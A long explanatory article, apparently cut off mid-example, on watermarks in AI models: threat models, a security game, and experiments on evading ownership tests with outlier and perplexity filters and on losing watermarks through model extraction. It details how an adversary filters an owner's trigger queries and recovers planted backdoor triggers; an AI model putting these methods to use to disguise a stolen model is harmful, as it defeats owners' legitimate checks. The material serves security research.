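# Testing a model watermark against outlier detection and model extraction, and what the threat model must specify

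## Model watermarks and what a claim of security says

A model watermark is a secret behaviour that a developer trains into an AI model to recognise copies of it. Developers want one because a capable model costs a great deal to train and almost nothing to copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount this case in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, along with another from the same year in which the team behind a model called Llama3-V built it from another group's model without giving credit, then withdrew it after public scrutiny.

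A watermark lets a model's owner, the party that trained and marked it, show that a model running elsewhere descends from its own, but it does not stop anyone from taking the model. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, call this a weak form of protection because the owner must first suspect unauthorised use and then get some access to the suspect model. The adversary has a copy of the model and wants to use it without the copy being recognised. Whether the watermark is secure depends on what this adversary can do, so any claim of security depends on assumptions about the adversary, even when they are unstated.

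### A watermark in an image classifier

To watermark a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as cats and ships, the owner might collect a hundred abstract patterns that belong to none of the classes. The owner gives each pattern one of the ten labels at random, so one might be labelled "ship" and another "cat". The patterns are the trigger inputs and the labels are the prearranged answers. The owner then trains the model a little further on these pairs until it reliably gives the prearranged answers. A scheme by Adi and colleagues works roughly like this, according to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021). Other schemes in the survey stamp a white square onto photographs of one class and give them all the label of another, or use pictures of an unrelated subject, such as cars for a classifier of animals.

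The extra training need not damage the model. Large neural networks often have more adjustable parameters than their task requires, and *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) attributes the possibility of planting odd answers to this spare capacity. Security researchers call such planted behaviour a backdoor. The owner checks that accuracy on ordinary photographs has hardly dropped, then stores the trigger inputs, their labels and the settings used to make them, which together form the key.

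Months later a competing service appears, and its answers look familiar. The owner sends it the hundred patterns and counts how many prearranged labels come back. A model that someone else trained independently has never met these pairs. Because the owner drew the labels at random from ten, such a model will match about ten of them, whatever it makes of the patterns. An unaltered copy will match nearly all. Lukas and colleagues write this share, the watermark success rate, as

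$$\Delta(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(a_i,b_i)$$

where $a$ lists the $N$ prearranged answers, $b$ lists the suspect model's answers, and $\delta$ equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. The ownership test declares the suspect a copy if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. With rates of about 0.1 on one side and nearly 1 on the other, the owner has plenty of room to place the threshold. The room shrinks once an adversary starts working on the copy.

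All of this depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone who has the hundred patterns can train the model to answer them differently, or can refuse to process those pictures. But with every watermark of this kind, running the ownership test through an interface requires the owner to send the trigger inputs to a server that the adversary controls.

Some watermarks avoid that moment because they are stored as a pattern of bits in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The owner must then read the suspect model's weights to find the pattern, and an adversary who offers the model only through an interface will not share them. Boenisch therefore treats testing by query as the more realistic case.

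### Other marks with similar names

The word "watermark" also refers to signals in generated text and images. A text watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words so that a detector can later tell that a passage came from that model, and an image watermark does something similar with pixels. Both are used to trace a piece of content to its source, whereas the owner of a model watermark queries a suspect model to find out what that model descends from. Xu and colleagues point out that some methods write a signal into a model's weights but still serve only to trace the text it produces, so the signal's location does not determine which kind of watermark a method is.

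The adversaries differ too. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) considers a provider, Alice, who generates images for users and hides each user's identification number in the images. The adversary, Eve, is a user who wants to make images that carry someone else's number. Because nobody has stolen a model in this scenario, a proof that Eve must fail would be useful to Alice but not to the owner of the ten-class classifier.

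In the older sense, a fingerprint is a trait that a model has without anyone planting it, such as a statistical pattern in its weights or its answers to images very close to the border between two classes. An owner can look for a fingerprint after the model has leaked, but must insert a watermark beforehand. The word "fingerprint" has since come to cover planted marks too. Xu and colleagues call both kinds fingerprinting and describe the planted kind as "invasive", and researchers who work on language models often speak of inserted fingerprints where those who work on classifiers speak of watermarks. Lederer and colleagues instead use "fingerprint" for a mark that differs from customer to customer, so that the owner can tell which of them passed the model on.

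### How a copy comes about, and two ways of hiding it

The simplest way to copy a model is to take its weights. A customer may receive them lawfully under a licence and then sell access to the model in breach of the terms, which is one of the scenarios Lederer and colleagues start from. An adversary can also get the weights through a leak, such as Mistral's, or a break-in. In each case, the adversary has white-box access, which means it can read and change every parameter, and its copy includes the watermark.

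An adversary without the weights can still extract a model through black-box access, which means querying the model through its interface. The adversary submits many of its own photographs to the owner's classifier, records the labels it returns, and trains a new classifier on these pairs. The new model can be nearly as useful as the original. It may also pick up the watermark, but Boenisch stresses that nothing guarantees this.

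An adversary with a copy of the model can try to remove the watermark or evade the ownership test. To remove the watermark, the adversary might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on fresh data until the odd answers fade, or prune it, which means deleting weights the model hardly uses on ordinary photographs. Evasion leaves the watermark in place and interferes with the test. The adversary can blur or compress every incoming image in the hope of spoiling the trigger inputs, or pick out suspicious queries and answer them falsely. The adversary can also combine several models stolen from different owners and return the majority's answer, since the watermarked answer from any one model will usually be outvoted.

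The sources differ in what they call evasion and where they separate it from removal. Boenisch calls it "suppression", and Lederer and colleagues call it "invalidation". Lukas and colleagues count blurring and compressing inputs as removal attacks, because they define a watermark as removed once the test no longer finds it. That definition is reasonable enough for an owner who can only query the model through an interface. But if a court orders the adversary to hand over the bare weights, the owner can run the test again without the adversary's filter and find a watermark that was evaded, but not one that was removed. Evasion also takes ongoing work, because the adversary must apply it to every query from every paying customer.

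### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the adversary's goal, access, knowledge and resources, and what counts as success. Changing any of these can change whether the same watermark is judged secure.

We have assumed so far that the adversary wants to use the copy without the owner recognising it. The risk of being caught then depends on where the copy runs. Boenisch observes that a copy used in secret, with no outside access, will probably never be tested. Other adversaries may add a watermark of their own and claim that the model was originally theirs, which leaves a court with two watermarks and no way to tell which came first. Even a watermark that nobody can remove may fail against this attack, because the dispute is over which watermark establishes ownership.

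Access includes both whether someone has the model's weights or only an interface, and what that interface allows. An interface may return only the winning label, or it may return a confidence score for each of the ten classes, which gives far more to train a copy on. It may also limit how many queries a customer can send.

Boenisch ranks what an adversary may know from weakest to strongest: that a watermark exists, the model and its parameters, the watermarking scheme, some of the training data, and some of the trigger inputs. An adversary that knows the scheme and fits its attack to it is called adaptive. Evaluators who assume such an adversary follow the principle, stated by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The practical reason, given in *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon,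 2005), is that an owner may keep the scheme confidential, but nobody can measure how much protection that gives, so an evaluation cannot rely on it.

An adversary's resources are mainly data and computing power. It makes sense to limit these, because an adversary with enough labelled photographs and computing time could train its own classifier instead of stealing one. Lukas and colleagues therefore let the adversary have correct labels for at most a third of its data. They do not limit computing power, but they report how long each attack takes as a share of the time needed to train a model from scratch, and leave readers to judge whether the attack would be worthwhile.

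Finally, the threat model must specify the success criterion, which consists of the threshold $\theta$ below which the watermark success rate must fall and the tolerated loss, the drop in the copy's accuracy that the adversary will accept. Without a limit on the loss, every watermark fails the test, because an adversary can destroy it by resetting all the weights at random, even though the resulting classifier gets only about one photograph in ten right. If the evaluator tolerates no loss at all, a watermark may pass even though an adversary could have erased it while losing only half a percentage point of accuracy.

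Watermark developers have often left parts of the threat model unspecified. Lukas and colleagues examined eleven schemes whose developers claimed they withstand removal. For seven, the developers did not say whether the claim covered model extraction. For one, they limited the adversary's computing time, and for the other three they claimed resistance to any removal attack. These claims differ too much for a reader to rank the schemes by them.

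### The security game

Cryptographers like to turn a claim of security into a game with fixed moves, so that "secure" means that the adversary cannot win more often than it should. Lukas and colleagues do this for model watermarks. In the terms of the classifier, their game goes as follows:

1. Someone trains two good, unmarked classifiers for the same task, $M$ and $M_0$, and gives $M$ to the owner.
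2. The owner embeds the watermark with its secret key $T$ and prearranged answers $m$, which yields the marked model $\hat M = \text{Embed}(T, m, M)$.
3. The adversary applies an attack $\mathcal{A}$ to the marked model and derives a copy, $M_1 = \mathcal{A}(\hat M)$. Depending on the attack, it works from the weights or only from the answers to queries.
4. A fair coin, $b$, decides whether the owner receives the independent model $M_0$ or the copy $M_1$. The owner does not see the coin.
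5. The owner runs the ownership test, which returns 1 for "copy" and 0 for "independent". The adversary wins if

$$\Pr[\text{Verify}(T, M_b) = b] \le 0.5 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, so the adversary wins if the owner does hardly better than guessing. Lukas and colleagues also require the copy to be about as accurate as the marked model, which rules out the random-weights trick.

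The independent model in step 4 is what makes the game worth playing. Suppose that the test recognises a copy with probability $d$ and wrongly accuses an independent model with probability $f$. The coin is fair, so the owner is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(d-f)$$

and the adversary wins as soon as $d - f \le 2\varepsilon$. Now imagine an owner who is tired of missing copies and lowers the threshold $\theta$ to zero. The test then catches every copy, but it also convicts every other classifier in the world. Both $d$ and $f$ equal 1, the owner is right half the time, and the adversary has won without doing anything. An owner who never accuses anyone does equally badly, with $d = f = 0$. Only the gap between the two rates counts.

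Even with a carefully set threshold, a poor choice of trigger inputs can lead to wrong accusations. One scheme uses adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier err, together with similar images that the classifier still gets right. The owner trains the model to give all of them their correct labels, which serve as the prearranged answers. Boenisch reports an objection by Namba and Sakuma that many developers now train their models to resist adversarial examples anyway. Such a model may label the trigger inputs correctly without having been stolen, and so be mistaken for a stolen one.

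The game is easier for the owner than real detection in one respect, because it presents a copy half the time. An owner searching for copies will mostly test unrelated models, so even a small $f$ can produce more false accusations than true ones. The game also doesn't let the adversary plant a rival watermark. Its rules specify only part of the threat model: they give the goal and the success criterion, but leave open the access, knowledge and resources of the adversary $\mathcal{A}$. Two research groups can therefore both report that the owner won the same game, even if one tested an adversary that fine-tunes for an hour with standard settings and the other tested one that has studied the scheme for a month.

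### Robustness and security

Work on watermarks for images, film and sound has long distinguished between those two adversaries. In *Considerations on watermarking security*, Kalker (2001) asked what security means for a watermark and urged caution about analogies with cryptography. Kalker's definitions are still in use. Kalker defines a robust watermark as a hidden channel inside the content that reduces visible quality only a little and whose capacity "degrades as a smooth function of the degradation of the marked content". If a user compresses a marked photograph slightly, the detector should become slightly less certain rather than lose the mark all at once.

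Security, by contrast, is "the inability by unauthorized users to have access to the raw watermarking channel", a definition Kalker (2008) repeated in a talk to engineers, *Past and Future of Digital Watermarking*. Access includes removing, reading, writing and modifying the hidden signal. The word "raw" marks the difference from cryptography, because an adversary can wipe out a signal without knowing what it means. Kalker's example was a DVD with a hidden instruction such as "never copy". Encrypting the instruction would achieve nothing, since anybody may read it and the only harm comes from someone altering it.

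Robustness and security also apply to the classifier's watermark. A licensed customer may fine-tune the classifier on holiday photographs or shrink it to fit on a phone. The watermark is robust if the trigger inputs still get most of their prearranged answers afterwards. It is secure if deliberate, planned attempts to defeat it also fail.

Security is better distinguished from robustness by whether the attacker tries to learn something about the watermark than by the attacker's intention alone. *Collusion Issue in Video Watermarking*, by Doërr and Dugelay, gives both criteria. Under the intention criterion, robustness concerns regular customers, and security concerns people who mean to defeat the system. But Cayre and colleagues note that a person may compress an image specifically to destroy the watermark, and the compression is the same operation whatever the motive. Under the learning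 criterion, compressing an image blindly is a matter of robustness, while collecting many marked images to see what they have in common is a matter of security. Cayre and colleagues quantify this learning by defining the level of security as the number of marked items an adversary must observe before it can estimate the secret key accurately.

Robustness can be treated as security against an attacker that knows nothing about the watermarking scheme and learns nothing during the attack. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) ranks its tests of image watermarks by how much the attacker has to work with, from full knowledge of the detector, to queries to the detector, to access only to a stand-in for it. In the last case, the "blind scenario", the attacker applies standard processing with no feedback, which is the classic robustness test. Evidence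 that a model watermark survives fine-tuning and pruning at ordinary settings belongs to this blind scenario. Surviving the same operations is evidence of security when someone has chosen the learning rate, data and layers with the watermarking scheme in mind.

The literature on model watermarks tends to blur this distinction because it often uses "robustness" for resistance to every kind of attack. Lukas and colleagues do so throughout, and they include resistance to adversaries who design attacks against particular schemes.

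### Where outlier detection and extraction come in

Outlier detection is a form of evasion used during the ownership test. The adversary already has a working copy of the model and offers it as a service. It does not know the trigger inputs, but it may guess that they look unlike the photographs customers normally send, as abstract patterns do. It therefore puts a filter in front of the copy that scores how unusual each incoming image is and gives the most unusual ones a random label or no answer. The adversary needs ordinary images to calibrate the filter and access to the queries, which it has as the operator of the service. It does not need to change the model's weights. In the security game, the filter is part of the copy $M_1$ that the owner receives. The filter also wrongly flags some ordinary images, so the tolerated loss has to include them.

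Model extraction happens earlier, when the copy is made. The adversary uses its own photographs to query the owner's classifier and trains a new model on the answers. Those photographs will hardly ever include a trigger input, so the new model may never be trained on the behaviour that is supposed to identify it as a copy. An adversary can lose the watermark this way by accident. Someone who has already stolen the weights may also do it on purpose, by training a new model on the stolen model's answers. Language-model researchers call the same procedure distillation. Their models answer with whole passages of text, which give the new model far more to learn from than one of ten labels.

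## Outlier detection against the owner's test queries

An adversary that uses outlier detection to evade the ownership test gives every incoming input $x$ a score $s(x)$, which is higher the less $x$ resembles ordinary traffic, and picks a cut-off $t$. The service then responds as follows:

$$\text{response}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the copy's answer} & \text{if } s(x)\le t\\ \text{a substitute answer} & \text{if } s(x)>t\end{cases}$$

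The substitute can be a random label, a refusal or the output of some other model. As long as it does not come from the copy, the watermark success rate falls to about what an independent model would score. Hitaj and Mancini (2018) presented this as a new attack in *Have You Stolen My Model?*. They preferred random labels to refusals because refusing certain images might make the owner suspicious.

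Backdoor research also uses outlier detection to find planted examples in training data before a model is trained on it. An adversary who has stolen finished weights has no such data to search. Other methods inspect the model itself, and the best known, Neural Cleanse, needs no suspicious queries. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. A backdoor makes this change much smaller for its target class than for the rest. Neural Cleanse expresses the gap as an anomaly index and reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2. The adversary can then treat the change found for that class as a guess at the trigger and retrain the copy to classify images containing it correctly, which is watermark removal rather than evasion.

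A watermark can pass one of these checks and fail the other. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to process trigger inputs in much the same way as ordinary ones. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small grey clothing images, this watermark had an average Neural Cleanse index of 1.24, too low to be detected, while a conventional watermark scored 8.84. Yet outlier detectors placed in front of a copy of the model caught more than nine in ten of the entangled watermark's trigger inputs.

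### How a detector scores an input

Local Outlier Factor, one of the detectors in that experiment, measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours. The adversary first turns each input into a list of numbers. These can be pixel values or activations, which are the outputs of the units in one of the copy's hidden layers. Inputs then become points with distances between them. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ ordinary inputs nearest to $x$, and let $\rho(x)$ be the density around $x$, roughly one divided by the average distance to those neighbours. The score is

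$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(x)}$$

A score near 1 means that the data around $x$ is about as dense as the data around its neighbours. A score of 5 means that the data around the neighbours is five times as dense, so $x$ is relatively isolated. Because the comparison is local, a rare kind of coat does not count as an outlier merely because few pictures resemble it.

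Isolation Forest uses random splits instead of distances. It picks one of the numbers at random, such as the activation of a single unit, and splits the sample in two at a random value of that number. It repeats this on each part until every point is alone. A point far from the others usually takes fewer splits to isolate than a point in the middle. The program builds many such trees and averages the number of splits for each point $x$ to get $\bar h(x)$. The score is $2^{-\bar h(x)/c}$, where $c$ is the number of splits that a typical point needs. Typical points score about 0.5, and points that separate quickly score closer to 1.

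The adversary can fit either detector using only ordinary inputs, plus the copy's weights if it wants to use activations. A trained classifier also needs examples of triggers, because it learns to separate inputs labelled as ordinary from inputs labelled as triggers, and its score is the estimated probability that an input is a trigger. The adversary doesn't have the owner's triggers, so it has to make its own by guessing or by following a published scheme. A classifier trained on abstract patterns may then miss a trigger that is a photograph with a small white square in the corner.

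For text, the usual score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the input. If the input consists of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the language model gives each token the probability $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ after reading the ones before it, then

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 90 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 90 equally likely tokens. The adversary can measure perplexity with a small public language model and needs some ordinary queries to set the cut-off.

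### Experiments on image classifiers

Hitaj and Mancini trained a classifier as their detector, reusing the stolen model. They removed the model's output layer, passed images through the rest, and trained a small three-layer network on the resulting features. Half of the training images were clean photographs, and the other half were abstract images, some generated with a script and some collected online, to imitate the abstract triggers of the scheme by Adi and colleagues. Each pass through the data took less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop. With five well-known image classifiers as the stolen model, the detectors were between 92.97 and 95.81 percent accurate.

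Hitaj and Mancini conclude that fewer than one trigger in ten would get past the detector, but their accuracy figures don't quite establish this. On a test set with equal numbers of triggers and clean images, 93 percent accuracy means that the percentage of triggers missed and the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged add up to 14. The errors could all be missed triggers, in which case 14 percent of triggers would get past the detector, or they could all be false alarms. Hitaj and Mancini also argue that customers would still get good service because the stolen model is good, but that depends on the false alarm rate, which the accuracy figure doesn't show separately.

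Jia and colleagues considered an adversary that suspects its copy has an entangled watermark, filters the queries, and answers the flagged ones with a random prediction. Both of their detectors used the activations of the last hidden layer, which worked consistently better than using the images themselves. Local Outlier Factor detected 99.93 percent of the trigger inputs and lowered the copy's accuracy on ordinary images by 7.0 percentage points. Isolation Forest detected 92.82 percent and lowered accuracy by 8.64 points.

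The catch rates are striking because this watermark is supposed to make the model represent triggers and ordinary pictures alike. The entanglement evidently left enough difference in the last hidden layer for a general-purpose detector to find. Jia and colleagues still count the result in the watermark's favour, since the adversary can hide the watermark only by making its copy worse. Whether that is a defence depends on how much loss the adversary will tolerate and whether hiding the watermark requires that much loss.

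### What false alarms cost the adversary

The accuracy loss reveals roughly how many ordinary pictures the detector flagged. Suppose that the copy is right on 90 percent of ordinary pictures, which is close to the accuracy in the experiment. A random label out of ten is right 10 percent of the time. Each flagged picture therefore costs 0.8 correct answers on average, and if the detector flags a share $p$ of ordinary pictures, the loss is

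$$p\,(0.90-0.10)=0.07,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.0875$$

Local Outlier Factor would thus have flagged about 8.75 percent of ordinary pictures, and the same calculation gives 10.8 percent for Isolation Forest. These are probably underestimates, because the calculation assumes that the copy does as well on flagged pictures as on others, and unusual pictures tend to be harder. If the copy got only 70 percent of the flagged pictures right, a loss of 7 points would mean the detector had flagged 11.7 percent.

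Suppose a model receives a million customer queries and 100 test queries from the owner. At a false-positive rate of 8.75 percent, the detector flags 87,500 customer queries and nearly all of the owner's, so only about one flagged query in 877 is the owner's. A bank that used such a detector to find suspicious payments would soon give up, because employees would have to check every alarm and nearly all would be false.

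The adversary gives all 87,600 flagged queries a random label, so it never has to find out which ones came from the owner. This lowers accuracy from 90 to 83 percent, and the drop would be the same if the owner sent ten test queries or none. The precision of the alarms (the share that are real) is therefore almost no help in judging whether the attack is worthwhile. For that, the adversary needs to know what share of triggers it catches and how much usefulness it loses on ordinary queries.

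The adversary can also reduce the loss of accuracy by answering flagged queries with something better than a random label. Suppose it has trained its own weaker classifier, which gets 80 percent of the flagged pictures right. Answering flagged queries with that classifier lowers accuracy by $0.0875\times(0.90-0.80)$, or less than one percentage point. This does not help the owner, because an independent classifier gives the prearranged answers only about as often as chance. The 7-point loss that Jia and colleagues report therefore comes from answering at random, and an adversary with some labelled pictures could lose much less.

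### Perplexity filters for language models

Some trigger inputs for language models are far easier to spot than abstract pictures. A program typically makes them by starting with a string of tokens and repeatedly swapping in tokens that make the model more likely to give a chosen answer. The search doesn't reward readable text, so it often produces a jumble of word fragments from several alphabets.

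Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked three schemes of this type: ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint. The first two look for such strings in an unaltered model, so they are fingerprints in the older sense, while MergePrint also trains the model on the strings it finds. The adversary scored each query with a small language model and refused to answer if the perplexity was too high. To see where the cut-off should lie, Nasery and colleagues compared the perplexity of RoFL's triggers with that of queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the two groups hardly overlapped.

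With Llama-3.2-1B as the scoring model, the filter blocked essentially all the triggers of all three schemes, and the service's scores on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following hardly changed. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, was enough in most cases, although it stopped only about 90 percent of the RoFL triggers made for one larger model. The adversary therefore escaped the ownership test with almost no loss in performance, compared with a 7-point loss in the clothing experiment.

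Nasery and colleagues note that perplexity is the best possible statistic for a closely related problem, telling text that a language model might produce from tokens drawn at random. The reason is short. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, every random string of length $n$ has the same probability, $V^{-n}$. The average log-likelihood ratio per token is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(x)}{V^{-n}}=\log V-\log\text{PPL}(x)$$

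For strings of the same length, ranking by perplexity is equivalent to ranking by likelihood ratio, so no other test catches more random strings at the same false-alarm rate. This helps the adversary when the owner's triggers resemble random strings, but it doesn't guarantee that perplexity is the best test when the triggers are ordinary sentences.

Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, measured the perplexity of a sample of ordinary queries to models that handle both pictures and text. It averaged 76 and never exceeded 805, while the lowest value among ProFLingo's triggers was 1,028. An adversary could set a cut-off at 1,000 and flag every one of those triggers without refusing any of the ordinary queries in the sample.

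### Trigger inputs that look ordinary

The obvious reply is to make triggers that a filter cannot distinguish from customers' queries. *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this for images by hiding the owner's logo in ordinary pictures. An encoder network blends the logo into a picture, and a second network is trained to distinguish the result from an untouched picture. The two train against each other until the changes are almost invisible. The classifier learns to give each altered picture a label chosen at random. Li, Zhang and colleagues call these "blind" watermarks.

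They then tested the triggers against an adversary who had a tenth of the training data, made their own triggers for each scheme, and trained a detector on them. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen trigger higher than a randomly chosen ordinary picture. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A simple detector scored above 0.94 on earlier schemes and about 0.5 on the blind triggers. A stronger detector, built on the features of a large image classifier, reached 0.98 on the earlier schemes but only 0.65 on the blind ones.

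A detector with an AUC of 0.65 is of little practical use to the adversary. If the scores of triggers and ordinary pictures follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about 77 percent of ordinary pictures to catch 90 percent of the triggers. With an AUC of 0.98, it has to flag only about 5 percent. Blind triggers therefore withstand the detectors that Li, Zhang and colleagues tried.

The owner of a language model can watermark it by training it to give unusual answers to ordinary questions. In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared one such scheme, HashChain, with an older one that uses improbable instructions and with two versions of their own scheme. One version hides the trigger in code by renaming a variable, and the other hides it in the word choice of Shakespearean prose. They measured perplexity with two language models, then trained the watermarked model further on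 Dolly and UltraChat, two public collections of instructions and conversations.

| Trigger input | Perplexity (Mistral / Llama 3) | Success rate before further training | After Dolly | After UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable instructions | 410 / 1,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural questions (HashChain) | 38 / 86 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Code with a renamed variable | 13 / 39 | 100% | 34% | 98% |
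| Shakespearean prose | 104 / 276 | 100% | 76% | 89% |

The natural questions would probably pass a perplexity filter, but the watermark that relied on them disappeared completely after further training. The watermark that used improbable instructions survived the training, but those instructions would be easy to filter out. Making a trigger more natural to avoid detection may therefore make the watermark easier to remove through further training. The trade-off isn't strict, since the code triggers have the lowest perplexity of all and still did much better than HashChain.

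Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, offer evidence of why natural triggers fade. They trained a model further on ordinary instructions and measured how strongly the training pushed on the numbers that represent each token. The push was about 24 times as strong for tokens in natural English triggers as for tokens in triggers that mixed several less common languages. It was weaker still for tokens in garbled triggers. Ordinary training data contains many of the words used in natural triggers, so further training keeps changing the parts of the model that those triggers rely on.

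Cui and colleagues use mixed-language triggers as a compromise. Every word is real in some language, but few customers would write the combination. These triggers had a mean perplexity of 96, compared with 89 for ordinary text, 153 for natural-language triggers and 1,302 for garbled triggers. Customers may also set off natural-language triggers by accident. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened about 60 percent of the time when the trigger phrase came at the end of a sentence.

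But an adversary can use a different detector. Language-identification software flagged 37 percent of the bare mixed-language triggers. When Cui and colleagues placed each trigger inside a question written mostly in one language, the rate fell to about 4 percent, close to the 3 percent for ordinary questions in the same languages. Those ordinary questions are a fair baseline for a service with many customers who write in Bengali, Thai or Polish. A service whose customers nearly all write in English could divert every question in another language to a substitute model and lose little.

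A query can also have a low perplexity overall and still contain a conspicuous part. Suppose that a trigger of 8 tokens with a perplexity of 1,300 sits in a paragraph of 92 tokens with a perplexity of 40. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability per token, so the whole query has a perplexity of about 53. For this reason, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) measures the perplexity of the inserted fragment separately from that of the full query. An adversary can similarly slide a short window along each query and score the query by the window with the highest perplexity. This would also produce more false alarms, because surnames, serial numbers and typing errors have high perplexity too.

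### Comparing answers instead of queries

Even an ordinary-looking test query must draw an unusual answer from the stolen model to identify it as a copy. An adversary with an independent model can look for answers that differ between the two models. Zhao and colleagues built such an attack for models that answer questions about pictures. A small reference model scores the query's perplexity, then both models answer the query. If the query looks odd or the two answers have too little in common, the service returns the reference model's answer.

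This attack defeated a scheme whose queries were fluent. The scheme, Parameter Learning Attack, slightly alters a picture so that the model, when asked to describe a skier, replies with a fixed phrase about a conference. Its queries had an average perplexity of 47, lower than that of ordinary queries, so a perplexity filter would have let them through. But the reference model described the skier, and the mismatch revealed the trigger. Only 7 percent of the triggers still worked on one stolen model and 11 percent on another. Running the reference model added about 14 percent to the computation, and the attack flagged fewer than 5 percent of ordinary queries.

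The same trick works poorly for a classifier that returns one label. If the adversary used the weaker classifier's label whenever the two disagreed, it would always return the weaker classifier's label, and stealing the better one would have been pointless. It could override the copy only where the weaker classifier is very confident, but it would still return the weaker label in some of the cases for which it wanted the copy. Long answers are easier to compare, because two descriptions of a skier can share many words while one is much better. But the customers most likely to get the small model's answer are those whose questions it misinterprets.

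One defence is to spread the evidence across the words of a sensible answer. In SIF, which Zhao and colleagues propose, a slightly altered picture makes the model favour words from a secret half of the vocabulary while still describing the picture correctly. The owner counts those words, but the description looks normal to anyone without the secret list. About 85 percent of the triggers survived the comparison with the reference model. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, judge whether each exchange was an ownership test. It flagged 4 percent of SIF's exchanges and 86 percent of those from the conference scheme.

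SIF is less resistant to an adversary that processes every incoming picture than to one that looks for suspicious ones. JPEG compression reduced the share of working triggers to 18 percent, and resizing reduced it to 23 percent. Unrelated models matched none of the triggers, so a patient owner might still have a case.

Nasery and colleagues found that models are often abnormally confident when they recite memorised answers to natural questions. An adversary who watches the copy's probabilities can therefore suppress such an answer without recognising the query. Training less firmly to reduce this confidence would make the watermark easier to lose in later fine-tuning.

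*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, a scheme that avoids both odd queries and fixed answers. The owner sends ordinary questions from the model's field and checks how the answers organise their meaning against private templates. This organisation is the watermark. The paper mainly considers adversaries who don't know the templates or the detection rules, but it acknowledges that someone who observed many ownership tests over a long period might learn enough to build a more targeted filter. The operator of a stolen copy is well placed to do that, because every test of the copy passes through the operator's server.

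## Model extraction and whether the watermark is copied too

An adversary that extracts a model never receives the owner's weights, so its copy can acquire the watermark only through the answers to its queries. Whether this happens depends on which queries the adversary sends, how much information each answer contains, and what kind of model it trains on the answers.

### The steps and variants of extraction

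Once the adversary has the answers of the owner's model $f$ to its inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it trains its own model $g$ to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g(x_i),f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far apart two answers are. The owner's trigger inputs hardly ever appear in this sum.

If the interface returns only the winning label, $\ell$ is small when the copy gives that label a high probability. If it returns the probabilities of all the classes, the copy can learn to match them, for example 70 percent for ship and 25 percent for aeroplane. In that case $\ell$ is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k f_k(x)\log\frac{f_k(x)}{g_k(x)}$, where $k$ runs over the classes. The full probabilities can contain traces of a watermark even if those traces never change the winning label.

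The most useful queries come from the same source as the owner's training data, but adversaries often have few such inputs. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, call this the adversary's main limitation. An adversary with a few real inputs can make more by altering each one in the direction that most changes the output of its unfinished copy, then querying the owner's model with the results and training the copy again. An adversary with no real inputs can send public photographs of other subjects, as in the Knockoff attack, or train a second network to generate images, which is called data-free extraction.

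The copy may have the same architecture as the owner's model or a different one. The adversary can also train a second copy on the first copy's answers.

### How extraction loses a watermark

Jia and colleagues demonstrate the loss of a watermark on a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which ordinarily lie between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if their sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner watermarks the classifier by making it answer 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, whatever $x_1$ is. Inputs with $x_2=-1$ are trigger inputs, because $x_2$ is never negative in ordinary inputs.

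The owner's network is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+2-1\big)$$

where $R(z)=\max(0,z)$ and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network answers 1 if the result is above 0.5, which happens when the number inside $\sigma$ is positive. On ordinary inputs, $R$ changes nothing, and that number is

$$x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+2-1=x_1+x_2-1$$

This is positive exactly when the sum exceeds 1, so the network does its task perfectly. At $x_2=-1$, the term $R(x_2)$ is 0 and $R(x_2+2)$ is 1, which leaves $x_1$. The network therefore gives the prearranged answer, 1, for any $x_1$ above 0.

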